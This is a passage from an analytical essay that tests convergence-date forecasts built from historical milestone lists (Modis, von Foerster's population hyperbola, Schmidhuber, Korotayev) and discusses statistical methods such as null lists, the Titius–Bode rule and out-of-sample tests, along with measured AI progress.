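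The right-hand column also shows how updating the list keeps the convergence date in the future. Without AI, the list converges in 2010, long before Modis compiled it. Adding one recent milestone moves the date into the future. A compiler who updates the list every couple of decades can repeat this indefinitely, and each version will fit a straight line well.

The date of AI also affects Modis's bell-shaped curve. Dating AI to 2012 shortens the interval after the Internet from 28 years to 17, which makes the Internet's contribution to complexity about 65% larger. Modis sees signs that the intervals have recently begun to shrink more slowly, and the earlier date would weaken those signs. From the Renaissance to modern physics, the intervals on his list shrink by an average factor of 2.5 per step. Over the two steps since then, the average is 1.3 with AI in 2023 and 1.6 with AI in 2012. Some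 slowdown remains with either date, but two steps are weak evidence for it, and the first step depends on the group of events that Modis dates to 1949.

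## How dated forecasts from such patterns have turned out

Several predicted convergence dates have already passed, including Adams's 1921 and Panov's 2004. It is hard to say whether those forecasts failed, because a list of milestones provides no quantity to check on the predicted date. World population can be measured, and in 1960 the physicist von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot used it to make the clearest forecast of this kind. The hyperbola they fitted to population data put the convergence date on Friday, 13 November 2026.

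### The population hyperbola

The three started from 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to repeat another. A least-squares fit gave:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7%, and the convergence date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left until that date halves.

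The theory behind the curve was that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and grow faster per head. In most species, individuals compete, so growth slows as numbers rise. If the growth rate per person is proportional to the number of people, the total follows a hyperbola. As late as 1983, the physicist Richard Fowler described world population with an equation of this form in *Binary Population Growth Processes*.

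The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the formula's population figures were at most about 12% too low, a respectable result for a curve with three constants. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says that the formula began to falter around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of schedule at the halfway point in 1994, but by 2010 the data no longer supported the model. Willms instead proposed curves with a ceiling, which need five adjustable constants. Ordinary demographic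 projections had been more accurate throughout, including a 1958 United Nations projection of about 6.3 billion people for 2000.

The forecast failed earlier than a comparison of totals suggests. In 1970 population was 12% above the curve. Its growth rate had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, and in the mid-1970s it fell below the rate the formula required. The lead then took almost twenty years to disappear. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The total was still ahead, but population was then growing by about 1.8% a year and the formula required 2.5%.

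The 1960 paper had argued that its forecast was fairly safe. By its reckoning, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and the forecast extended only 4% beyond the last observation. These margins show how precisely the data determine the date if the curve is right, but they are not evidence that it is right. The 4% figure is correct in calendar years, since 69 is about 4% of 1,958, but it is misleading because, on the same formula, population had grown roughly thirtyfold in those 1,958 years and would have to grow without limit in the next 69. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

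The part of the theory about technology held up reasonably well, and food production mostly kept pace, but the forecast was wrong about births. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, but elsewhere the paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population steady, and estimates that this would require roughly halving the birth rate. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Population growth therefore slowed in much the way the paper had recommended, though it has not yet stopped.

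A failed forecast date is easy to replace by adjusting the curve's constants. *End of the world in 2026?* includes an app for doing this, and suggests that a convergence date near 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well. But on that curve, population grows by about 1.6% a year in 2026 and the rate is rising, while the actual rate is below 1% and falling. The original curve had the same fault in the 1980s.

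### Did von Foerster mean it?

Von Foerster probably did not mean the forecast literally. In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he "does not really believe" in the infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem. Cohen calls the exact date a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but its error of 5.5 years is too large to identify a month or a day. Von Foerster's paper also traces the curve back to a first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

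Von Foerster, however, never said in print that the article was a joke. MacEachern (2026), who went through his papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes how he answered critics with spirited defences of the article, then never wrote about human population again. His training as a magician may partly explain this. He also mistook a reader's deadpan letter to *Science* for a serious one, and had to revise his withering reply when he learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke.

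As the date approached, *Science* published a reflection by Javier Birchenall on the paper's modelling, its successes and its eventual failure, as Rocha (2026) describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks Birchenall missed the irony. According to Rocha, the paper was meant to show that one can't extrapolate the past of a system that adapts, and that people should act before the planet's limits did it for them. This is plausible, but Rocha is an admirer writing decades later. The paper concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up for at least three more generations, which doesn't sound like a warning against extrapolation.

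Most of the other coverage treated the date as a curiosity. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) called the estimate "dead wrong" and noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births. Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world and concluded that we can learn little from them about the future, but a good deal about what worried people at the time.

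Von Foerster's beliefs matter little for judging the curve. The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, but population stopped growing that way. Decades before 2026, anyone with census data could see this and calculate the formula's error. The milestone forecasts can't be checked in the same way, because there is no data comparable to a census for them.

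### Modis's missing milestones

Modis's exponential fit predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and his logistic fit predicted one around 2033. In an update some twenty years after the original article, Modis reported that none of the first three had appeared. He took this as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary, and suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

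Modis counted those dates from the Internet milestone in 1995. If he had counted from 2000, as he did in 2002, the same exponential would have given 2013, 2020 and 2023. He declared the exponential wrong before 2023, the year to which he later dated AI.

By 2025 Modis counted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and the printing press. The 2023 date for AI is fifteen years later than the first milestone the exponential curve predicts, counting from 1995, and ten years earlier than the first one the logistic curve predicts. A ten-year error is normal for the logistic curve. The exponential curve was off by a factor of 2.1 for this interval, after being off by no more than a factor of about 1.6 for any earlier interval since the invention of writing. If one accepts the 2023 date, this is moderately good evidence against the exponential.

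However, the result depends on that date. The table scores forecasts of the interval after 1995, with AI dated to either 2023 or 2012, when AlexNet succeeded in image recognition. Each cell gives the factor by which the forecast interval was too short or too long.

| Date of the AI milestone | Exponential (13 years) | Hyperbolic (17 years) | Logistic (38 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.3, too short | about right | 2.2, too long |
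| 2023 | 2.1, too short | 1.7, too short | 1.4, too long |

If the AI milestone is dated to 2012 instead of 2023, the logistic curve's forecast becomes the worst of the three and the forecast from Korotayev's hyperbola is almost exact. Modis justifies 2023 with a rule that dates an event to when society began to feel its impact. But he stated that rule in the same article that added the milestone, when he already knew what both curves had forecast.

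In the 2025 article, Modis notes that AI came ten years early but doesn't count this against the curve. He defines a milestone's complexity by the interval that follows it, so he takes the early arrival to mean that the Internet added more complexity than he had thought. He then refitted the curve and moved the next milestone to 2050 or 2052. Under this definition, any arrival date would have been a measurement of the Internet's complexity, so the forecast can be found wrong only by comparing the date with the original curve.

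The contents of the forecast also changed. Nanotechnology and bioengineering were originally part of the cluster expected in 2033. After AI was counted as a milestone without them, they were moved to the next milestone, alongside neuroscience and quantum computing.

### Schmidhuber's point in 2020

Schmidhuber's series of halving intervals has steps around 2020 and 2030 and converges in 2040. He made the checkable prediction that by 2020 many computers would have substantially more raw computing power than a human brain.

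He had estimated that the supercomputers of 2006 had about 1% of a brain's power. The fastest at the time, IBM's Blue Gene/L, ran at about 280 trillion operations per second, which puts a brain at about 28,000 trillion. In 2020 the fastest machine, Japan's Fugaku, reached about 440,000 trillion, or 16 brains, and a handful of others also exceeded one brain. The forecast was therefore right for the leading machines, though "many" is an overstatement. Top speed had risen about 1,600-fold in 14 years, while his rule of a factor of 1,000 per decade implied a rise of roughly 16,000-fold.

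This partial success is very weak evidence for the series. Schmidhuber made the hardware forecast by extrapolating the speed of computers, and he could have done so without the historical entries, such as Sumer and the Mongols. The series itself implied a turning point as important as the earlier entries, at some time from 2018 to 2022, given that he allowed an error of about 10% of the time left before 2040.

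Those five years include a pandemic, the first approved mRNA vaccines, the protein-structure prediction program AlphaFold 2, and the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A supporter could pick any of these, though a sceptic could say that none belongs on a list with agriculture and writing. It is also hard to think of a recent five-year period without candidates.

Schmidhuber asked whether self-improving programs would start a runaway evolution at the step around 2030, about a hundred years after Kurt Gödel's paper on the limits of proof. Because this was a question, it can't be scored as a forecast. Measured AI progress is a better guide to the answer than the spacing of the dates on his list.

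### Korotayev's several turning points

Korotayev fitted convergence dates of 2027 for Panov's list and 2029 for the Modis–Kurzweil list, and he reads them as the start of a slowdown. Both dates are still ahead in December 2026, but the curve can already be checked against recent milestones. Continuing his hyperbola from the Internet milestone puts the next four in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, whereas Modis's latest list has only one after the Internet, in 2023.

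Taken at face value, the milestones have already dropped below the curve, as Korotayev predicted. But list-makers may need time to recognize milestones, and a list compiled in 2050 may include four from between 2012 and 2026. The existing lists don't yet show which explanation is right, so people who expected either a slowdown or acceleration can feel confirmed.

Korotayev has also defended different dates, from a 2020 study he wrote with Leonid Grinin and others. In *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, a 2020 interview with Technology Networks, he said that a singularity had already occurred in 2018 and that the world was now decelerating. He predicted that a new wave of acceleration would begin around 2030 and reach another singularity in 2106, "give or take 20-30 years".

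These dates come from a scheme of production eras. The hunter-gatherer era lasted 30,000 years, the agrarian era 9,400 and the commercial-industrial era 525. The present "cyber" era, which began in 1955, should last 135 to 160 years. Each era is shorter than the one before, by factors of about 3, 18 and 3 to 4. Because the ratio is not constant, the forecast relies instead on the claim that every era passes through six phases in fixed proportions.

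Probably nothing that happens before the 2070s could contradict this forecast. A slow 2020s would fit the deceleration after 2018, a fast 2030s would fit the new wave, and the final turning point can fall anywhere in a window of 40 to 60 years. The long-range claim that the 22nd century will bring fewer discoveries than the 21st is clearer, but nobody reading it now will probably be able to check it.

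Some of the supporting remarks are easier to judge. Korotayev said that experts expected breakthroughs in only two or three of twelve fields of AI, with growth slowing in the others. This has held up badly, since AI has advanced much more broadly and Modis now gives it a milestone of its own. Korotayev also said that the number of truly important patents had fallen since the 1950s and 1960s. Patents can be counted, but he gets the decline by excluding the many he regards as trash, so this claim also depends on a judgment about which inventions matter.

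### Who decides what counts

None of these forecasters said in advance what would qualify as a milestone, or named anyone else to judge. Modis himself decided that no milestone had occurred in 2008, 2015 or 2018. A more generous judge could have counted smartphones and social media for 2008, the first computer victory over a professional Go player for 2015, and the first babies with edited genes for 2018. These are weak candidates compared with the steam engine, but counting them would raise the exponential's number of correct forecasts from zero to three.

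Modis thinks the problem is small for recent history because people instantly recognised the importance of most milestones, such as the Internet and AI, but his own dates suggest otherwise. Computers were exchanging messages over the Internet's predecessor in 1969, 26 years before the date on his list, and AlexNet was several years old when he reported that no milestone had appeared. Schmidhuber warns that more recent events are harder to judge. He included a mathematical theory of universal AI in his entry for 2000, but asked whether anyone would consider it a milestone in the future.

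Slow recognition makes forecasts from converging curves especially hard to score. Modis's exponential puts the next milestone after 2018 less than a year and a half later, and the rest within another year or so. If people take a decade to agree that an event was a milestone, the series will have ended before anyone can score its last ten or twenty steps.

Forecasters can also be inconsistent about what kind of event counts as a milestone. In the 2020 interview, Korotayev described the Black Death and the asteroid that killed off countless species as mere fluctuations around a long-term trend. But two years earlier he had fitted a hyperbola to Panov's list of milestones, which includes the end of the dinosaurs.

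A forecast's score can change even after it seems settled, because later compilers may group the events differently. Modis's "Modern physics" milestone averages 19 entries spread over decades. If someone in 2060 put AI into a similar cluster with advances in robotics and bioengineering from the early 2040s, the average date could easily be 2033, and the logistic forecast that missed by ten years would then look exact.

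## How to test a milestone fit before forecasting from it

A milestone fit can mostly be tested before the forecast date. Waiting for that date is slow, and list-makers can still argue about the result. A straight line supports a law of acceleration only to the extent that the line is more likely under the law than under selection and plotting alone. This applies to the near-perfect fits to two lists that Korotayev took as evidence of "sufficiently rigorous global macroevolutionary regularities". The ratio of the two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the prior odds of the law by this ratio gives the updated odds.

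Suppose a sceptic gives the law a 20% chance, then sees a list that fits it with an R² above 0.99. If the law holds, the chance of such a fit might be 95%. If there is no law, but the compiler merged neighbouring events and covered nine powers of ten, the chance might be 80%. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2. Multiplying the sceptic's prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio raises the probability of the law from 20% to 23%.

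Now suppose the sceptic instead compares the law with dates scattered evenly over calendar time, which might produce such a fit once in a thousand lists. The ratio is then 950, and the 20% becomes 99.6%, even though the chart is the same. Testing a fit therefore requires an honest description of how the list would look without the law, and a prediction on which the law and that description disagree.

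### Compiling the list blind

The compiler should write down the inclusion rule before looking at any dates. The rule has to cover every choice, from what counts as a milestone to where the list stops. Even an honest compiler who can adjust these choices after seeing the chart will tend to pick the version that looks most regular.

People who don't know the hypothesis should then apply the rule, preferably in several separate teams. One group could rank events by importance from undated descriptions, and another could date the events. The rankings would also test the equal-importance assumption, which no published fit has done. Blinding removes deliberate and half-deliberate tuning, but not the preference for recent events. The students who drew 72% of their world-historical events from the past century showed that preference without trying to fit a curve.

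Comparing milestone lists compiled in earlier centuries is one of the clearest ways to tell whether a pattern reflects a real law or the selection of events. If the law is real, lists from 1800 and 1900 should converge on the same date, but if selection produces the pattern, the 1900 list should converge about a century later.

The French philosopher Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, written in 1793 and 1794, provides a usable example. It divides the past into nine epochs, and the last four end with the Crusades (1095), printing (about 1450), Descartes (1637) and the French Republic (1792). In 1794 the first three of these dates were 699, 344 and 157 years old, so each was about half as old as the one before, and they converge on 1845. The fourth was two years old. This looks a lot like crowding towards Condorcet's own time, although including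 the Republic moves the convergence date to around 2540.

A list from 1947 supports the opposite conclusion. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) quotes four upswings in human history that François Meyer, a French theorist of evolution, dated to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The last three dates converge around 2170, more than two centuries after Meyer wrote. But his list ends well before his own time, and adding the atomic bomb in 1945 would move the convergence to about 2029. Two lists of four dates are weak evidence. Old encyclopaedias and school chronologies could supply a hundred more lists, provided that someone first fixes the rule for choosing them.

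### Null lists and the Titius–Bode rule

The next step is to simulate lists of events whose dates follow no law. The analyst draws events at random at a steady rate, applies the same inclusion rule, grouping, averaging and search for the best convergence date as in the real analysis, and counts how often the result is as regular as the real list. The simulation must include every choice the analyst was free to make. Earthquake researchers reported false log-periodic patterns because they hadn't allowed for how their own processing affected noise.

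Astronomers have had a long argument of this kind about the Titius–Bode rule, an eighteenth-century formula for the distances of the planets from the Sun:

r = 0.4 + 0.15 × 2^i

Here r is the distance in astronomical units (the Earth's distance is 1), and i is 1 for Venus, 2 for the Earth and so on. From Venus to Saturn the rule is accurate to about 5%, if you leave a place empty between Mars and Jupiter. It also passed two tests on new data, because Uranus, discovered in 1781, and the first asteroid, discovered in 1801, were both close to where it predicted. But Neptune, discovered later, is at 30.1 units, while the rule predicts 38.8. Mercury fits only if its i is minus infinity.

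*Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997) describes how widely statisticians disagreed about the strength of the evidence for the Titius-Bode rule. In 1969 I. J. Good compared the rule with planets placed at random in the logarithm of distance. He left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, guessed a penalty for doing so, and got a likelihood ratio of 300 to 700 in favour of the rule. In 1971 Bradley Efron repeated the calculation with a different null model, in which the gaps between planets must widen outwards, and got 8 to 5. He remarked that fitting three parameters to ten points with three exceptions brings a statistician to "the far edge of the known world". Conway and Zelenka later got a ratio of about 1.

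Efron's null model assumes that the gaps widen, but Hayes and Tremaine object that no physical principle requires this and that at most 12% of the random systems they considered stable had widening gaps. A null model that assumes much of what the rule predicts will make any evidence for the rule look worthless. Similarly, a critic of a milestone fit who assumes that compilers space events evenly on a logarithmic scale has built the pattern into the null model.

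Hayes and Tremaine based their own null model on physics. They placed nine planets at random on a logarithmic scale of distance, from 0.2 to 50 astronomical units, and discarded every system in which two neighbours were too close together for stable orbits. Because the exact minimum spacing is unknown, they tried nine versions of this rule, from no minimum at all to a very strict one, and kept 4,096 systems for each. They then fitted a general version of the planetary distance rule, a + bcⁱ, to every random system and to the real one.

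With no minimum spacing between random planets, the misfit of the real planets was three to six times smaller than the random average. With strict spacing, the real planets fitted about as well as the random ones. Hayes and Tremaine then allowed the random systems the same exceptions that astronomers had made for ours: one inserted gap and up to three ignored planets. The real planets again fitted better, with a misfit at least ten times smaller than the random average. Hayes and Tremaine attributed this to the exceptions, which people had designed for these particular planets. They concluded that stable planetary systems tend to be regularly spaced and that the rule has no further significance.

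A minimum distance between planets has the same effect as merging neighbouring milestones, since both remove the small gaps and leave a nearly geometric series. The inserted gap resembles the three empty ranks that Chaline and colleagues left for undiscovered horses. However, gravity keeps planets apart, while the minimum gap between milestones may exist only because the compiler merged neighbouring ones.

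### What the exoplanets added

Planets around other stars allowed a fairer test, because nobody had adjusted the rule to suit them. In 2013 Timothy Bovaird and Charles Lineweaver used a general form of the rule to predict 141 undiscovered planets in 68 systems. Huang and Bakos searched Kepler space telescope data for 97 of them and found five (*Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, 2014).

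Many of the missing planets could be too small to see or have orbits tilted out of view. Huang and Bakos therefore estimated that a search should have found about 15 planets if the predictions were right, or about 10 if very small planets are more common. If the predictions were right, the chance of finding five or fewer would be about three in 1,000 in the first case and seven in 100 in the second. The result counts against the rule, but how strongly depends on the sizes of the undetected planets.

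Eight tightly packed systems that fitted the rule badly give a more specific reason for doubt. The predictions added 20 planets to these systems to make them fit. The search should have found about four of those planets but found none. It also found an unpredicted planet in a system that had fitted very well, which made that system's fit far worse.

In *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions*, Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen (2014) predicted another 228 planets and picked out the 77 most likely to be visible. They expected about 15% of these, or around a dozen, to be found. Even if it turns out wrong, this is a much better forecast than most milestone forecasts, because other astronomers can check it by counting the planets.

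*Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) still concludes that the rule is a universal physical law. In its comparison, 32 real systems fit the rule much better than 4,000 random ones. But the random systems average an R² of about 0.90, and they weren't required to be stable. Hayes and Tremaine also found that real systems fit the rule better than random ones when there was no stability requirement, but the advantage disappeared once they required realistic spacing between planets.

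### Moving the anchors and hiding the latest events

Even a fit that does better than the simulated ones needs a realistic margin of error. The analyst should refit the series after dropping each milestone in turn, shifting each one by its dating error, and swapping in other events from the same group, then report the full range of convergence dates. The convergence date moves almost year for year with the last milestone, so the margin should be at least as wide as the range of reasonable dates for that milestone.

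The analyst should then hide the latest milestones, fit the rest and predict the hidden ones. The table shows the results of this test for Modis's 2003 list, with artificial intelligence added at 2023, the date Modis gives. Each forecast comes from a geometric fit to all the earlier milestones. For comparison, the last column gives a simple forecast with no acceleration, which assumes that the next interval will be as long as the last one.

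| Hidden milestone | Date on the list | Geometric fit | Same interval again |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, transistor | 1950 | 1952 | 2025 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 1977 | 2000 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2023 | 2006 | 2040 |

The geometric fit gets the first milestone almost exactly right, while its rival is 75 years late. The rival does better on the Internet. Both miss artificial intelligence by 17 years, in opposite directions, although dating AI to 2012 would favour the geometric fit. Overall, these results mildly support acceleration. They provide little evidence on whether the acceleration is in the history itself or comes from how the milestones were selected, because Modis grouped the first two long after they happened. A real test needs a list that someone fixed before the hidden events took place.

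Such a test should score each model by the probability it assigned to what actually happened. If the law gave a 40% chance to the decade in which the next milestone fell, and the rival gave it 20%, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and the sceptic would multiply the odds on the law by 2. Three such successes in a row would multiply the odds by 8, raising the sceptic's probability for the law from 20% to 67%. R² can't be used this way because it measures fit to points the analyst has already seen.

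Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a good example of comparing curves by how well they predict later data. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola with a convergence date, to the early data from four measures of AI capability. It measured each curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out single observations, or a tenth of the data at a time, changed which curve predicted best.

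On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI found clear acceleration but couldn't determine its exact form. On the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best.

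### Population and output

For acceleration in general, the best evidence comes from quantities that people can measure without choosing events. Roodman modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The core of the model is one equation:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output, and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is 0, but if B is above 0, the growth rate rises with output and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. He also added random shocks at every moment, so the model gives a range of possible histories instead of one curve. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years.

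He then varied the data. Extending the series back a million years gave a median of 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he used one observation per decade or per year after 1950. Errors in the ancient figures mattered much less. Multiplying or dividing the earliest values by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, moved the date only to 2043 or 2050. Fitting population instead of output gave 2175, mainly because births have fallen worldwide.

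The model also did badly when Roodman refitted it before each observation, using only earlier data, and checked where the new figure fell in the predicted range. Growth was surprisingly high during the first century of the industrial revolution and has been surprisingly low since 1960. On a smooth curve of this kind, the growth rate is 1/[B(t* − t)]. In 2019, 28 years before t*, that is 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. The actual economy had doubled since 2000, which takes average growth of only about 3.7% a year.

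These series also rest partly on indirect estimates. Historians have copied and adjusted one another's population estimates, and for most dates before 1500 Roodman had to infer income per person from population. Still, the overall acceleration is too large to come from such errors, and these series are far better evidence of it than any milestone list. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019, while its earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years.

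A good fit is much weaker evidence for a convergence date than for past acceleration. Roodman describes a model by Ronald Lee in which population and technology can grow ever faster without becoming infinite at any date. Another model, by the economist Robin Hanson, treats history as a sum of ordinary exponential processes that took over from one another. Both can describe an accelerating past, as can a model with a convergence date, but the three give different forecasts.

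Critics of hyperbolic growth focus on why the acceleration stopped. A comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a blog post about Roodman's work, points to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which population growth speeds up as population rises. The model fitted a million years of data until a couple of centuries ago, then failed because richer people stopped having more children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if ideas get harder to find, steady economic growth requires a steadily growing population. Models built this way are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880, and would predict acceleration again if higher output once more led to more people.

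Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues more generally that fast growth often slows down, and that anyone forecasting sustained hyperbolic growth needs a strong argument for it. He cites falling returns to research: drug approvals per billion dollars of spending dropped from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Roodman had already argued that output in his model can accelerate even while returns to research fall, because capital and labour grow too. He also thinks steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. He sees the fit as a warning that the economy is less stable than it seems, though he doesn't expect infinite output, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of a new acceleration.

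The critics have the stronger case on the past sixty years and on whether the curve can be used to predict a date. Roodman's broader point still holds, because a feedback that drove growth for thousands of years could return in another form. We can't judge whether it will from the shape of the old curve, and would have to study the feedback itself.

### Technology costs

Some trends are trusted because they have been tested repeatedly. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) tested cost trends for 53 technologies. They assumed that each technology's cost falls by a steady average percentage a year, with random shocks. For each technology, they took past years as starting points, estimated the trend from the few years before each one, forecast the costs that followed and recorded the errors.

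In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error is:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the size of a typical yearly shock, m is the number of years used to estimate the trend, and τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks. The first term adds up the future shocks. The second comes from small errors in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with every year ahead. With five years of data, the variance is 10K² five years ahead and 30K² ten years ahead, so the typical error is about 1.7 times as large at ten years. After Farmer and Lafond scaled the errors this way, errors for many different technologies followed almost the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate the likely size of a forecast's error in advance.

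*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond and colleagues, 2018) tested forecasts in which costs fall with cumulative production, and explained why they often give results similar to assuming that costs fall exponentially over time. The method has also done well against expert models. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined nearly 3,000 earlier projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020. On average, these projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year, but they actually fell by about 15% a year. The successful trends are steady exponentials with no convergence date, so they justify extending a measured trend for about a decade, with wide margins, but don't support fitting a hyperbola.

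### Direct measures of AI progress

AI progress has recently accelerated, though the size of the acceleration depends on the baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests instead that OpenAI's models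 sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, so each company may have had the same single speed-up at a different time. The start date also matters for the length of task AI can complete, which *METR Time Horizons* reports has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends on whether the feedback continues, which people can measure month by month without a list of milestones.

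### How much weight a successful fit deserves

Most of the tests can disqualify a fit but do little to confirm it. Selection alone can produce a straight and stable line, so passing tests of straightness and stability hardly makes the proposed law more probable. The law becomes more probable when it and selection predict different things and the law is right. This would happen if blind lists from several centuries converged on one date, or if a list fixed in advance repeatedly gave later milestones a higher probability than its rivals did. No published milestone list has passed either test, so for now the likelihood ratio between the law and selection is close to 1.

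Suppose a future list does better, and its combined results give a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of the law. Someone who had given the law a 5% chance should raise that to 21% and weight its forecast accordingly. If the chance of a new milestone in the next ten years is 80% under the law and 24% under a steady rate of one milestone every 36 years, the combined forecast rises from 27% to 36%. That change is useful, but the steady rate still gets 79% of the weight.

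Even this weight applies only to the next milestone or two, because the curve has to fail before its convergence date. The Titius–Bode rule, for example, correctly predicted the distances of Uranus and the asteroids from the Sun, but later failed for Neptune.
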